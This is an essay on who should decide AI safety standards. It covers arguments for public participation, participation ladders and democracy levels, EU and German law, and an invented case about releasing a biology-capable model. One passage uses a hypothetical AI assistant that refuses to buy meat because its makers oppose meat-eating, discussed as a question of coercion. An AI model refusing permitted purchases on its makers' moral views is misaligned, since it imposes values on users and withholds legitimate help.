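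It takes experiments to find out how often participation improves decisions. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, calls for more of them and warns against justifying democracy with evidence of wise crowds from limited settings. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that defenders of the argument could argue more modestly that people would be better off with a say in this particular case, which is easier to show than that they generally would be. On that reading, affected people have a strong claim to a say over fraud software and may have a weak one over something they have never experienced.

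### A fair procedure for people who disagree

Gabriel's argument would hold even if affected people had no special knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value, and that evidence and argument are unlikely to bring them to agree. Even if a developer discovered the true moral theory and built a model to follow it, many people would reasonably reject the theory, and the developer would be imposing it on them. Gabriel argues that if people are free and equal, nobody should impose values on them in this way. The task is therefore to find principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements.

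He considers three ways to do it. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people endorse for different reasons, as Muslims, Confucians and secular liberals might all endorse human rights. However, the principles with the widest support tend to give the least guidance. Most people agree that a machine should not injure anyone, but fewer agree on what it should provide. Written codes of AI ethics agree on some points, but a 2019 survey of 84 codes found that companies had written the largest share, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in the discussion.

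Another way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they are or what they believe. Gabriel thinks they would probably choose AI that is safe, and perhaps AI that keeps opportunities for human control and gives priority to the worst off. He also considers voting and public discussion, whose advantage over the thought experiment is that people who vote for a principle have actually endorsed it. Gabriel thinks this can make the principle binding on them.

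Only the last of these methods requires anyone to consult the people affected. A philosopher can reason from behind the veil of ignorance alone, and a researcher can look for overlapping consensus by reading. The argument therefore gives affected people a claim to fair treatment, but it gives them a say only with the further premise that their actual endorsement matters. Gabriel appears to accept something like this premise for powerful systems that operate nationally or worldwide. In a later talk at the University of Oxford, he criticised popular accounts of alignment for neglecting the need to justify AI systems to the people they affect. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this view in *A matter of principle?*.

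Defenders of experts reply that an expert can take moral disagreement into account by using a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which Steingrüber and Baum discuss. Its inventors designed it for people who don't know which moral theory is right. The expert weights each theory by how likely she thinks it is to be true, scores each option under each theory, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose she gives 60% to a theory under which a strict threshold scores 10 and a loose one 8, and 40% to a theory under which they score 2 and 9. The strict threshold gets 6.8 and the loose one 8.4, so she recommends the loose one, even though the strict one scores higher under the theory she thinks more likely. But she chooses the weights and decides that the two theories' scores share a scale. As Gabriel says of this kind of method, she would still have to justify her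 conclusions to people who reasonably hold different weights.

Fair procedures have a similar problem. Someone has to decide who votes and by what rules, and those rules rest on values that some people could reasonably reject. A vote to settle the rules would need rules of its own. Steingrüber and Baum regard this as a difficulty democrats have to answer rather than a refutation. They also worry that a diverse public might agree on so little that designers would have to fill in the rest, which would bring back the imposition the procedure was supposed to prevent.

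Developers sometimes train a model on thousands of people's judgements. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, argues that the leading methods of this kind do not give a model's answers political legitimacy on matters where people reasonably disagree. Steingrüber and Baum think this criticism misunderstands the methods, which are ways of getting values into a model. A committee of philosophers could use the same methods to install values it had chosen by itself. The dispute is partly about terminology, since both papers imply that collecting ratings doesn't make a standard democratic.

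The fairness argument is strongest against a company that sets everyone's standards alone. It is a weaker reason to let affected people decide instead of a parliament, since parliamentary elections also give each person one vote.

### Power, even when someone uses it well

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Seth Lazar defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. Those with power govern when they set and enforce the norms by which an institution works. A social media company, for example, governs when it uses software to decide which posts to remove. Lazar assesses those who govern by what they use power for, how they use it, and who they are. His argument, adapted to safety standards, has five steps.

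1. People who set the standards for widely used AI systems often govern others.
2. Such power is in tension with individual freedom, equality between citizens and a society's control over its own affairs, even if the powerful behave well.
3. Good results can outweigh this objection, but they don't remove it.
4. Only proper limits on the power, together with authorisation by the people it governs, can remove it.
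5. So the people who set these standards need authorisation as well as good judgement.

Lazar knows that some philosophers reject the third and fourth steps and hold that using power wisely is enough. His best example against them is in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). During the Covid pandemic, public health officials wanted phone apps that would tell people when they had been near someone infectious. An app that fed a central database would have helped human contact tracers, but it would also have recorded whom everyone had met. To work properly on most phones, an app had to use a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not help the tracers. Lazar argues that democratic health authorities should have made the choice, and it's hard to disagree, even if the companies chose well.

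Steingrüber and Baum examine a narrower version of the argument, about coercion. Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its makers think eating meat is wrong. They doubt that this coerces a user who can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. It would be different if the assistant became the only practical way to shop. Keeping several differently designed systems on the market might meet the coercion objection without giving the public a vote. This helps users, but many of the people affected by AI don't use the system that affects them. For example, a man whom police stop after a false face match never chose the software and can't switch to another.

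But Lazar's argument doesn't clearly favour that man over the rest of society. He thinks unauthorised power mainly wrongs the whole political community. If an unauthorised system reaches the right decision about someone, she often has no valid complaint of her own, although her fellow citizens do. On this view, the natural remedies are laws, regulators and elections. People who want affected groups to hold power of their own need further support for their position, such as evidence that elections leave those groups without any real control.

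### Existing democracy or more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes calls for more people to take a more direct part in more decisions about AI. He gives five objections. Added participation is poorly justified because it answers no real demand for legitimacy. It duplicates existing governance. It consumes resources, which leads to injustices. It is morally short-sighted, since the public has blind spots of its own. Finally, it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. Himmelreich would rather start with existing institutions, making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, so his dispute with advocates of participation is over how to democratise.

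Lazar's work offers an answer to the first two objections, although he did not write it as one. If companies govern people without authorisation, there is a demand for legitimacy, and the contact-tracing case shows that existing institutions can lose control of a decision. That case may only be an argument for stronger institutions, which is what Himmelreich wants. His third objection is harder to answer, because people with two jobs have less time for meetings than retired professors do.

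Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but, they contend, rest on misconceptions. They concede that democratisation may have real drawbacks but advise against dismissing it too early. Part of the trouble is that companies use the word in different ways. *Democratising AI* (2023) separates four meanings: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits and wider control over its governance. These can conflict. If the public wanted to restrict access to some kind of model, democratic governance would mean fewer people could use it. Someone can therefore object to giving everyone a powerful model and still support letting the public decide who gets one.

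A different warning comes from people who favour participation. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) argues that participatory exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. In a democracy, citizens have rights and decision-makers have to answer to citizens. A company that runs a workshop can choose who attends and what they are asked, and can ignore what they say. The paper gives the example of British colonial officials in Africa in the 1920s, who ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from this apparent participation. It also notes that invitations tend to miss the worst off, including people who cannot read well or don't belong to the right networks. Gabriel co-wrote the paper with several other researchers who worked at Google or DeepMind, so the warning came partly from inside the industry.

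Birhane and colleagues object to participation as a substitute for democracy, and their examples include participation that no company controlled. In one example, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in 10 days in 2018. They refused to share the recordings with companies because they wanted Māori people to build and benefit from any resulting technology. The speakers had power because they controlled something that companies wanted. Most people affected by AI control nothing that companies want, so they would need a law to give them comparable power.

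### A model that might help make a weapon

An invented case poses difficulties for every claim to decide what is safe. A company has trained a model that is exceptionally good at biology. It could speed up vaccine research, but tests suggest it might also help someone with a little laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen. The company can offer the model through a monitored service or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. The test results have to stay partly secret because they would show an attacker which steps the model helps with, and only a few dozen people in the country can interpret them. The worry has a precedent in chemistry. *Democratising AI* cites a tool that users could easily repurpose to discover new toxins for chemical weapons.

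The company has the model and the results, and it can act today. If it decides not to release the model, few people would question its right to be cautious, although patients might wait longer for a vaccine. Its claim to decide to release is much weaker, because it would earn the profits while strangers carried most of the risk. Liability would also deter it less than usual, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

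Experts are indispensable here because nobody else can estimate how much the model would help an attacker. But there are so few of them that a handful of consulting contracts could compromise much of the field. They also have no experience of the event they are forecasting, so their estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. Even with a perfect estimate, they would not know how much pandemic risk is worth accepting for a faster vaccine.

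A government can give its reviewers security clearances, see the results and prohibit the release. But it may also want the model for its own military, and its authority ends at its border. Because a virus would spread across that border, people in neighbouring countries would share the danger without having voted for anyone involved.

The argument from knowledge mostly fails to support giving affected people a say here. Dewey's method depends on trying a policy and correcting it, but a community can't undo a pandemic. Nobody has experienced the harm yet. Voters who cannot see the evidence would form their views from the same few public statements, which undermines Condorcet's independence condition, and on a technical question they might well be wrong more often than right. The arguments from fairness and power, though, are stronger than in almost any other case, because everyone is at risk,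 people disagree about how much risk is reasonable, and nobody can avoid the risk by choosing another product.

Secrecy limits public control but does not rule it out. Lazar argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those in power are using their power legitimately. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables, none of whom can prove their authority, and argues that the town has failed to give them authority at all. But he thinks explanations of how a whole system works can often replace explanations of each decision. A government could therefore publish the standard for releasing biological models, the names of the reviewers and how it chose them, while keeping the test results secret.

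### Who sets the limit and who checks it

One way to combine the claims is to let the public, through its representatives, decide how much risk to tolerate and let experts judge whether a model stays within that limit. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and they describe several ways to split the work. In one, the public says which considerations matter, and experts add any it has missed or veto particular ones. A limit set by the public and checked by experts is easier to explain, and it suits the biology case because voters don't need to see the secret results.

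If parliament sets the limit on risk and experts judge whether a model meets it, parliament also has to say how certain the experts must be. Suppose it decides that releasing a model may add at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 10,000 people. The experts' best estimate is 1 in a million, but they can't rule out 1 in 20,000. The model passes if the standard refers to the best estimate, but fails if the experts have to be nearly certain that the risk is below the limit. If parliament doesn't specify which it means, the experts will make a political choice while appearing to make a technical one.

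The way experts count risk raises the same problem. Ten models that each add a 1 in 100,000 risk together add about 1 in 10,000, so a limit for each release doesn't limit the total. Experts could also compare a new model with a world without AI, or with the models that attackers can already use. The second comparison makes almost any release look harmless if earlier releases were dangerous enough. The public would have to settle these matters too, and could do so only after experts had explained them.

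Information therefore has to pass in both directions. People can't sensibly choose a limit without knowing how much a stricter one would delay vaccines, and the experts who describe the options will influence the choice. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest arrangements that might help. They argue that collective decisions should begin with whether to develop a system at all and continue through the choice of data and objectives. On technical points, advocacy groups or regulators with enough expertise could represent the public. A deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight each group's preferences should carry at each stage. Nobody has tested the framework as a whole, and a council would be too slow for some decisions, but a council could still set limits before a particular company has a model to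 sell.

Experts would also need some protection from the company and the government. A regulator could let a second panel check the first panel's work and publish its reasons with dangerous details removed. If new evidence showed that a limit was impractical, the experts could ask the public's representatives to change it but could not change it themselves.

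## Which decisions can be shared, and how much power is handed over

*Decision power* is the ability to settle, block or reopen a decision, rather than just be heard on it. Its scope is the set of decisions it covers, and its degree is how far the people who hold it can determine each one. A parliament that limits how much pandemic risk an AI model may add makes the final decision on that limit, but it may have no say in how a developer trains the model. Patients surveyed about every part of a hospital's warning system can comment on all of it, but they can't settle any of the decisions about it.

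### Four stages of development

In the 2021 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe and colleagues divide the development of an AI system into four stages and name a dilemma at each. The stages form a cycle because problems at a late stage can send developers back to the first. Suppose a benefits office wants software to find fraud in child support payments.

The office begins with a *specification*, a statement of what the system is for, whom it serves, what it optimises and how people will judge it. The office could invite claimants, caseworkers, taxpayers' groups and lawyers for wrongly accused families, but the more people it includes, the harder it is to agree on requirements that a programmer can use. Dobbe and colleagues advise settling in advance only the disagreements that would prevent the system from working, and leaving the rest for stakeholders to judge as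 they arise. That is sensible, but someone has to decide which disagreements to settle first, and an official who postpones the question of whether to have the system at all has already decided to go ahead with it.

Developers then choose features, the pieces of information the model uses, and can choose too few or the wrong ones. A model without data on irregular working hours may flag a cleaner's changing income as a false declaration. If the office adds nationality, the model may treat foreigners as suspects. Claimants can point out the missing information, and they may object to the use of nationality even if it makes the model more accurate. A simpler model might catch less fraud but let families see why they came under suspicion. If people still object, the paper recommends that developers keep open the option of not designing the system.

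Optimisation means adjusting the model until it does well on the chosen criteria. The paper's dilemma is between verification and validation. It briefly explains verification as "was the right system built" and validation as "was the system built right", which reverses the usual meanings. Engineers normally use verification for checking that a system meets its specification, and validation for checking that it does what people need. In the usual sense, the fraud software could pass verification by flagging 90% of the old cases that investigators had labelled as fraud, but still fail validation if half the families it flagged had only misread a form. An office with a small budget may verify the software thoroughly and skimp on validation.

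At the last stage, integration, the software goes into use, and the dilemma is between exit, the ability to leave the system, and voice, the ability to get it changed. A family that needs child support cannot leave the only office that pays it. Dobbe and colleagues want both options to remain open, so this is not really a choice between them. As with most of their dilemmas, a team with enough time and money could satisfy both sides.

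The four stages are a useful guide to which decisions can be shared, but they don't determine how much power anyone gets. The benefits office could hold a public meeting at every stage and still ignore everything people said.

### Whether to build it at all

Bachmann and colleagues describe the decisions in more detail, starting before there is a system to specify. The left column below lists their eight decision points, and the right column gives invented questions for the benefits office.

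| Decision point | A question for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Authorising the use | Should software look for fraud at all? |
| Collecting data | May the office use tax or school records? |
| Labelling data | Does an honest mistake count as fraud in the training examples? |
| Choosing the type of model | Is a less accurate model better if caseworkers can explain it? |
| Setting objectives | How many wrongful accusations are acceptable for each fraud found? |
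| Fine-tuning | What principles should a model follow when it drafts letters to families? |
| Evaluating and deploying | Has the software met the limits people agreed on? |
| Adjusting it in use | Which current records may it consult? |

People can authorise a system conditionally. For example, they might agree to software that filters job applications only if tests show that its bias is low. They would then set the measure of bias and the limit before development starts. Bachmann and colleagues add that the finished system may need another collective decision, because it can be unclear whether the results meet the limit.

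They leave out monitoring after deployment, which they regard as a matter for higher-level governance. This is a serious gap for affected people, because once the software has mistakenly stopped a family's payments, they most want a say in whether to keep it running.

Early decisions limit later ones. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports that participation tends to feel token to people when it begins after someone else has fixed the objectives and datasets. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, describes a Danish case in which an AI system for health records required clinicians to record data in a new way, although the old way had worked well for them. They couldn't get the process changed, so they devised workarounds. Gautam calls the belief that AI is inevitable "AI realism", and he wants designers to explore solutions without AI alongside those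 with it. In the benefits office, a solution without AI might be a clearer form. If most wrong payments come from one confusing question, rewriting it could save more money than the software would, without accusing anyone.

### When a model has no particular purpose

The benefits office knows who its claimants are, but a company training a general-purpose model doesn't know whether customers will use it to teach algebra or to summarise medical notes. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attempts to involve outsiders in such models. Paid raters compared pairs of answers, members of the public voted on rules for a chatbot, specialists tried to provoke failures, and groups such as maternal health workers discussed risks in their own field. The development team almost always kept control over what to do with the results.

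Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two explanations for it. The first is that a few companies control the models and have little reason to share that control, especially if the law doesn't hold them liable for what customers do. The second is that when a model is meant for every setting, people are left discussing abstractions. A teacher can say a good deal about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but she has much less to go on when asked whether it's more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

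Their remedy adds two layers on top of the general model, or foundation. In the "subfloor", organisations in one field share data, rules and audits. At the "surface", people affected by a particular use decide whether they want it and on what terms. For software that transcribes medical appointments, patients' groups could pool recordings of accents the software handles badly and list the harms to test for. Each clinic and its patients could then decide whether to use it. Organisations in the subfloor could also bargain with the developer. For example, a journalists' union might negotiate payment for training on its members' articles, which one writer could not afford to fight for alone.

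Elmqvist and colleagues commented in 2025 that this proposal offers organisational workarounds but not a full design process. In 2026, Bachmann and colleagues went further, arguing that effective control requires separate authorisation for each use of a general-purpose system. That would reopen the question of whether to use AI in each setting, but it would also require more decisions. A hospital that used one model to draft letters, summarise notes and rank emergency patients would need three decisions, and another whenever staff found a new use. A separate decision is probably justified for ranking emergency patients but may not be for drafting letters.

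Local decisions also can't address every risk. A clinic can refuse the software, but it cannot stop the developer from releasing a more dangerous model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) includes safety thresholds for release among the decisions that the public might make democratically. The objection about abstraction is weaker here because a release threshold applies to everyone, including people who never use the model, and setting one requires little knowledge of any particular classroom or clinic. The main obstacle to sharing such decisions is that companies don't want to give them up.

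### From a survey to a veto

Planners were arguing about how much power to give residents long before AI. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on the subject, ranked citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to correct residents' opinions instead of listening to them. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents may hear about a plan, comment on it or get a few committee seats, but officials can still overrule them. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, quotes Arnstein's contrast between "the empty ritual of participation" and having the power to affect the outcome.

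The ladder is useful for exposing officials who describe a survey as empowerment. It is a less useful guide to what people should want, because the top rung is not always the best. If current patients had complete control of a hospital's AI budget, they might neglect people who will fall ill next year. A single rung also doesn't show which decisions people control. For example, residents could have complete control over a system's name but none over its purpose.

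*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) avoids the second problem by grading each project on why it involves people, what they may decide, who takes part and how. Each question has four modes. Designers consult people by collecting their preferences, include them by letting them discuss existing options, and collaborate with them by creating options together. In the fourth mode, people own the project and shape both the outcome and the process. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that ownership is always the right goal.

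They used the scheme to grade 80 research papers whose authors had used participatory methods to design an AI system.

| What participants could do or did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Give preferences or values, for instance in surveys and interviews | 68 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
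| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI | 0 |

Gautam cites this review but says that ten projects let people shape scope and purpose, perhaps because the review describes 8 of 80 as 10%. In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose who took part. None of the 80 involved participants early on in deciding how participation would work.

The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers found the papers. They searched for papers that described the design of an AI system, so a community that decided against AI would probably not have appeared. Gautam mentions rare cases in which communities did decide whether to use AI. The search method explains less of the rest of the table. Those projects were run by people who set out to involve others and wrote about doing so, yet they rarely let participants influence the model itself. Ordinary commercial projects are unlikely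 to have given people more influence.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Several blamed deadlines, funding and targets set by senior managers for limiting participation, and said they could discuss with participants how to deploy AI but often not whether to deploy it. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this better than nothing. Another regretted that the team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out those it most wanted to help. Some of these difficulties were real, since a volunteer who had to approve every design decision would have little time for anything else. But Delgado and colleagues reject the idea that any participation is better than none, because it can exploit people's work, strengthen those already powerful in a community or take the place of something more serious.

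### Levels of democracy

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for institutions that start with all the power, such as AI companies and regulators. They model it on the levels of automation in self-driving cars and illustrate it with rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

At level 0, the company writes the rules alone. At level 1, it asks a democratic body, such as a representative group of citizens, for recommendations and interprets them as it likes. At level 2, the citizens write usable rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3, the company loses its veto, though a rule may still be dropped if it proves technically or legally impossible to follow. At level 4, a binding process starts automatically in certain circumstances, such as when the company is about to deploy a new model. At level 5, democratic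 bodies also control when these processes happen and how they work.

The biggest step for affected people is from level 2 to level 3, but the step to level 4 is easy to underrate. If a company promises only to obey every citizens' panel it convenes, it can decide not to convene any without breaking that promise.

The scale measures how much power the institution has given away, not how democratic the recipients are. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews the company's moderation decisions, is at level 4 for individual posts because its rulings bind the company. Its wider policy advice is at level 1, and the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but can only inform the company's decisions, so they are also at level 1. Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, though these grades are not especially favorable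 to the company.

Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the top level for every decision. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, giving them more power could bind an institution to a poor decision. They argue that the case for handing over power is stronger when a decision harms outsiders, those people cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. The fraud software easily meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if stopped payments leave families without food. Some critics worry about delay. Ovadya and colleagues respond that democratic processes can be slow but need not be if people invest in better ones. They may be right, but urgent decisions will have to be made before those better processes are ready.

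### Could the participants have stopped anything?

Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. In Suresh and colleagues' summary, people whose data trains a model without their consent are participating as work, and a one-off focus group is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build the system. Sloane and colleagues also warn of *participation-washing*. *ONION* (2025), a paper on designing databases with their users, describes this as participation that serves legal or public relations purposes without meaningfully involving anyone.

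A simple test is whether the participants could have changed or stopped anything. The answer depends on what was still undecided when the organisers approached them, who could reject their conclusions and what would have happened if all of them had said no. Written evidence helps, because organisers can easily claim afterwards that they listened. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, includes a project only if documents show a way for affected or frontline people to influence decisions about it, so it excludes user testing without such influence.

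The outcome alone is a poor guide to how much power participants had. A plan may stay the same because everyone liked it, or it may change without participants having had any power, if the company adopted only the suggestions it already favoured. The test also has to be applied to a specific decision. If the benefits office lets families reword its warning letters but not question whether a letter should stop their money, they have power only over the wording.

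An organization can fail the test and still be honest. A hospital that tells patients their answers are only advisory, and later explains why it disagreed, has consulted them openly. If the hospital advertised the system as designed by patients, that would be participation-washing.

Companies can also appear to share decisions by giving people access to AI. *Democratising AI* distinguishes four meanings of democratisation, of which only governance concerns who makes the decisions. The other three concern access to AI or its proceeds. More than 1,000 volunteers helped to develop BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. This widened participation in development, but it didn't give a say in the model's release to people who might be harmed by others' use of it.

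Publishing a model's weights transfers some power. Anyone who downloads them can alter the model and run it without asking the developer, but has no control over other people's copies. Someone deceived by a fraudster using one of those copies gains no power from the release. The developer also decides whether to publish, unless someone leaks the weights first. Meta restricted the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and others it chose case by case, but the weights leaked about a week later.

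### What the law requires

A company can take back a power it gave voluntarily, which is one reason to look at powers that rest on law. Article 35(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, has provided for consultation since 2018. An organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must assess the impact and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. The organisation judges what is appropriate and may decline on grounds such as commercial interests or security. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, it should record its reasons if it doesn't ask, or if it goes ahead against the views it receives, and this written record is the main safeguard.

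The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private organisations such as banks that score people's credit, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They have to identify the groups likely to be affected and the harms they might suffer. They don't have to consult these groups, although the Act's non-binding preamble suggests involving the groups' representatives. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, which counts as informing on Arnstein's ladder. Both duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such uses until as late as December 2027.

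German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, have much more power over a narrower matter. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act of 1972, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The federal labour court applies this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. So if a warehouse operator wants software that plans routes and also records how fast each person works, the council can delay it and bargain over what it records. If the council and employer cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision, so the council has no permanent veto.

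The works council has a say only over technology that lets the employer monitor staff. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer could not see what they did there, so the court found no monitoring for the council to decide on. A worker who feared that ChatGPT would make her job worse or redundant could not use this right to object. The right also doesn't help customers or job applicants, who don't elect the council.

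The Democracy Levels scale does not fit this arrangement well, because it describes an institution handing over power it already holds. A German employer never had sole authority over monitoring technology, so it has none to take back if relations with its workers worsen. That security may matter more to workers than a higher level of power that depends on a company's goodwill.

### Who wrote the EU's code for general-purpose models

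Developers of general-purpose models can follow the AI Act's code of practice to show that they comply with the law. Nearly 1,000 people took part when the drafting began in September 2024, including academics and representatives of companies, civil society groups and organisations for authors and artists. The Commission's AI Office selected thirteen independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups, and these experts wrote the text. They published three drafts, collected comments on each and delivered the final version in July 2025.

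Participants had unequal access to the chairs, who held separate workshops with the developers of general-purpose models. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that this gave the industry a privileged position, and that civil society groups were limited to large online meetings in which they had little chance to speak. The workshops had a purpose, since the developers would have to follow the code and knew what was technically feasible. But the developers also had a strong interest in making the code less demanding, and the people who might suffer from a weak code had no equivalent way to answer them.

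Civil society groups could influence the wording, but they could not stop a change they opposed. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to a list of risks they might consider, despite objections from groups that work on fundamental rights. The experts drafted the text, and the Commission and the EU's governments judged whether it was good enough. Only developers could opt out, because signing was voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. They still had to obey the Act, but could try to show compliance in another way.

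For civil society, the code was a consultation with unusually wide scope. It covered how developers assess and reduce the gravest risks of their models, which none of the smaller participatory projects addressed. Modest influence over these rules could matter more than full control of one interface.

### More power where there is more risk

In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving people more power over AI systems that pose more risk. For low-risk systems, public comments and hearings would be enough. Medium-risk systems would require citizens' panels and workshops with stakeholders. For high-risk systems, stakeholder groups would share formal authority, including vetoes and a right of appeal. This seems a reasonable use of people's time, since few would want to spend much of it on low-risk systems.

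The difficulty is in measuring the risk. The paper scores four attributes of an incident from 0 to 1: its impact (*I*), how easily someone could exploit the system (*E*), how easily the harm could be repeated elsewhere (*R*) and how many people are exposed (*X*). Stakeholders give each attribute a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the simplest version of the score is

*w*<sub>I</sub>*I* + *w*<sub>E</sub>*E* + *w*<sub>R</sub>*R* + *w*<sub>X</sub>*X*

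Suppose a chatbot that answers questions about how to vote scores 0.9 for impact, 0.2 for exploitability, 0.3 for replicability and 0.4 for exposure, and that any overall score above 0.7 counts as high-risk. Its developer weights the four equally, which gives 0.45. Local voters care mostly about impact and give it a weight of 0.7, with 0.1 for each of the others, which gives 0.72. Only the voters' score is high enough to give them a veto, so whoever sets the weights and the cut-off decides whether they get one, even though both sides agree on every fact about the chatbot.

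Vetoes can block safety improvements as well as projects that deserve to be blocked. The paper lists seven kinds of stakeholder, from engineers and industry to affected communities and international partners. If each had a veto and a 10% chance of using it, independently of the rest, a project's chance of going ahead would be 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%. A group that can block any change to a hospital's warning system can also block the update that removes its false alarms, which keeps the more dangerous version in use. Limiting the veto to a system's launch, with a separate power to suspend the system later, would avoid some of these problems.

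Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge other difficulties. Deliberation takes resources that an organisation may not have, it is unclear how to choose legitimate representatives of a community, and powerful companies or governments may refuse to comply. Their six-year timetable starts with city pilots. Assessments become compulsory for some high-risk uses only in the third and fourth years, by which time a developer may have replaced its models several times.

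The table below places the main cases by scope and degree.

| Case | Decisions covered | Degree of power | Could participants stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical project in Delgado and colleagues' review | User interface | Consultation | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Use of a high-risk system at work | Information only | No |
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Planned high-risk use of personal data | Consultation, where appropriate | No |
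| Civil society in the drafting of the EU code | Rules for general-purpose models | Consultation | No |
| Meta's Community Forums | Company policies and products | Consultation | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Individual posts | Binding decisions | Yes, for those posts |
| German works councils | Technology that can monitor workers | Joint decision | Yes, until a conciliation committee rules |
| People who download published weights | Their own copy of a model | Full control | Only their own copy |
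| *The Last Vote*, high-risk systems (proposal) | Governance of the system | Shared authority with a veto | Yes |

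## Who counts as affected

A law could give affected people a veto over a hospital's AI system without saying who may use it. Patients and nurses would have a claim, and so might taxpayers, or people who will fall ill next year. The field's vocabulary doesn't help much. Dobbe and colleagues' 2021 list of terms counts everyone involved or affected as stakeholders, but its next entry defines a single stakeholder as someone with "a vested interest" in the system's performance, which sounds narrower. A man whom police stop after a false face match is affected, but few people would say he had a vested interest in the software. Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholder" so broadly that it often includes the general public.

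People can't vote on who belongs to the group without first deciding who may vote, and a vote on that would need voters too, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives the example of a treaty on Northern Ireland. A unionist might want the whole United Kingdom to vote on it, while an Irish nationalist would think that electorate arbitrary, and both could be dedicated democrats. Frederick Whelan, whom Arrhenius quotes, concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle such disputes.

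Arrhenius replies that nobody needs a vote to find out whom a decision affects. That depends on what people's interests are and how the decision would affect them, and both can be investigated. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, add that a decision can be democratic even if the rules for making it were not chosen democratically. They imagine a monarch who sets fair voting rules just before handing power to the people. If the people then deliberate freely and vote unanimously, their decision is democratic even though nobody voted for the rules.

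These replies address the logical puzzle but not the question of who should be on the list. A company could cite the story of the monarch to defend drawing up the list by itself.

### Affected or bound

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to Justinian's code of Roman law, which held that what touches all similarly must have the approval of all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he was also uneasy about it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections, and Dahl could see that the principle supported this.

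Taken literally, the principle can make it impossible to know who is entitled to vote until the vote is over. Suppose a benefits office asks affected people to vote on whether to adopt fraud-detection software. If they reject it, the software flags nobody, so no family was affected and none should have had a vote. If they adopt it, the families it wrongly flags for fraud should have had a vote. Counting everyone whom any of the options would affect would fix this, but the office also chooses the options, and it could offer only two versions of the software and leave out the option of doing without it.

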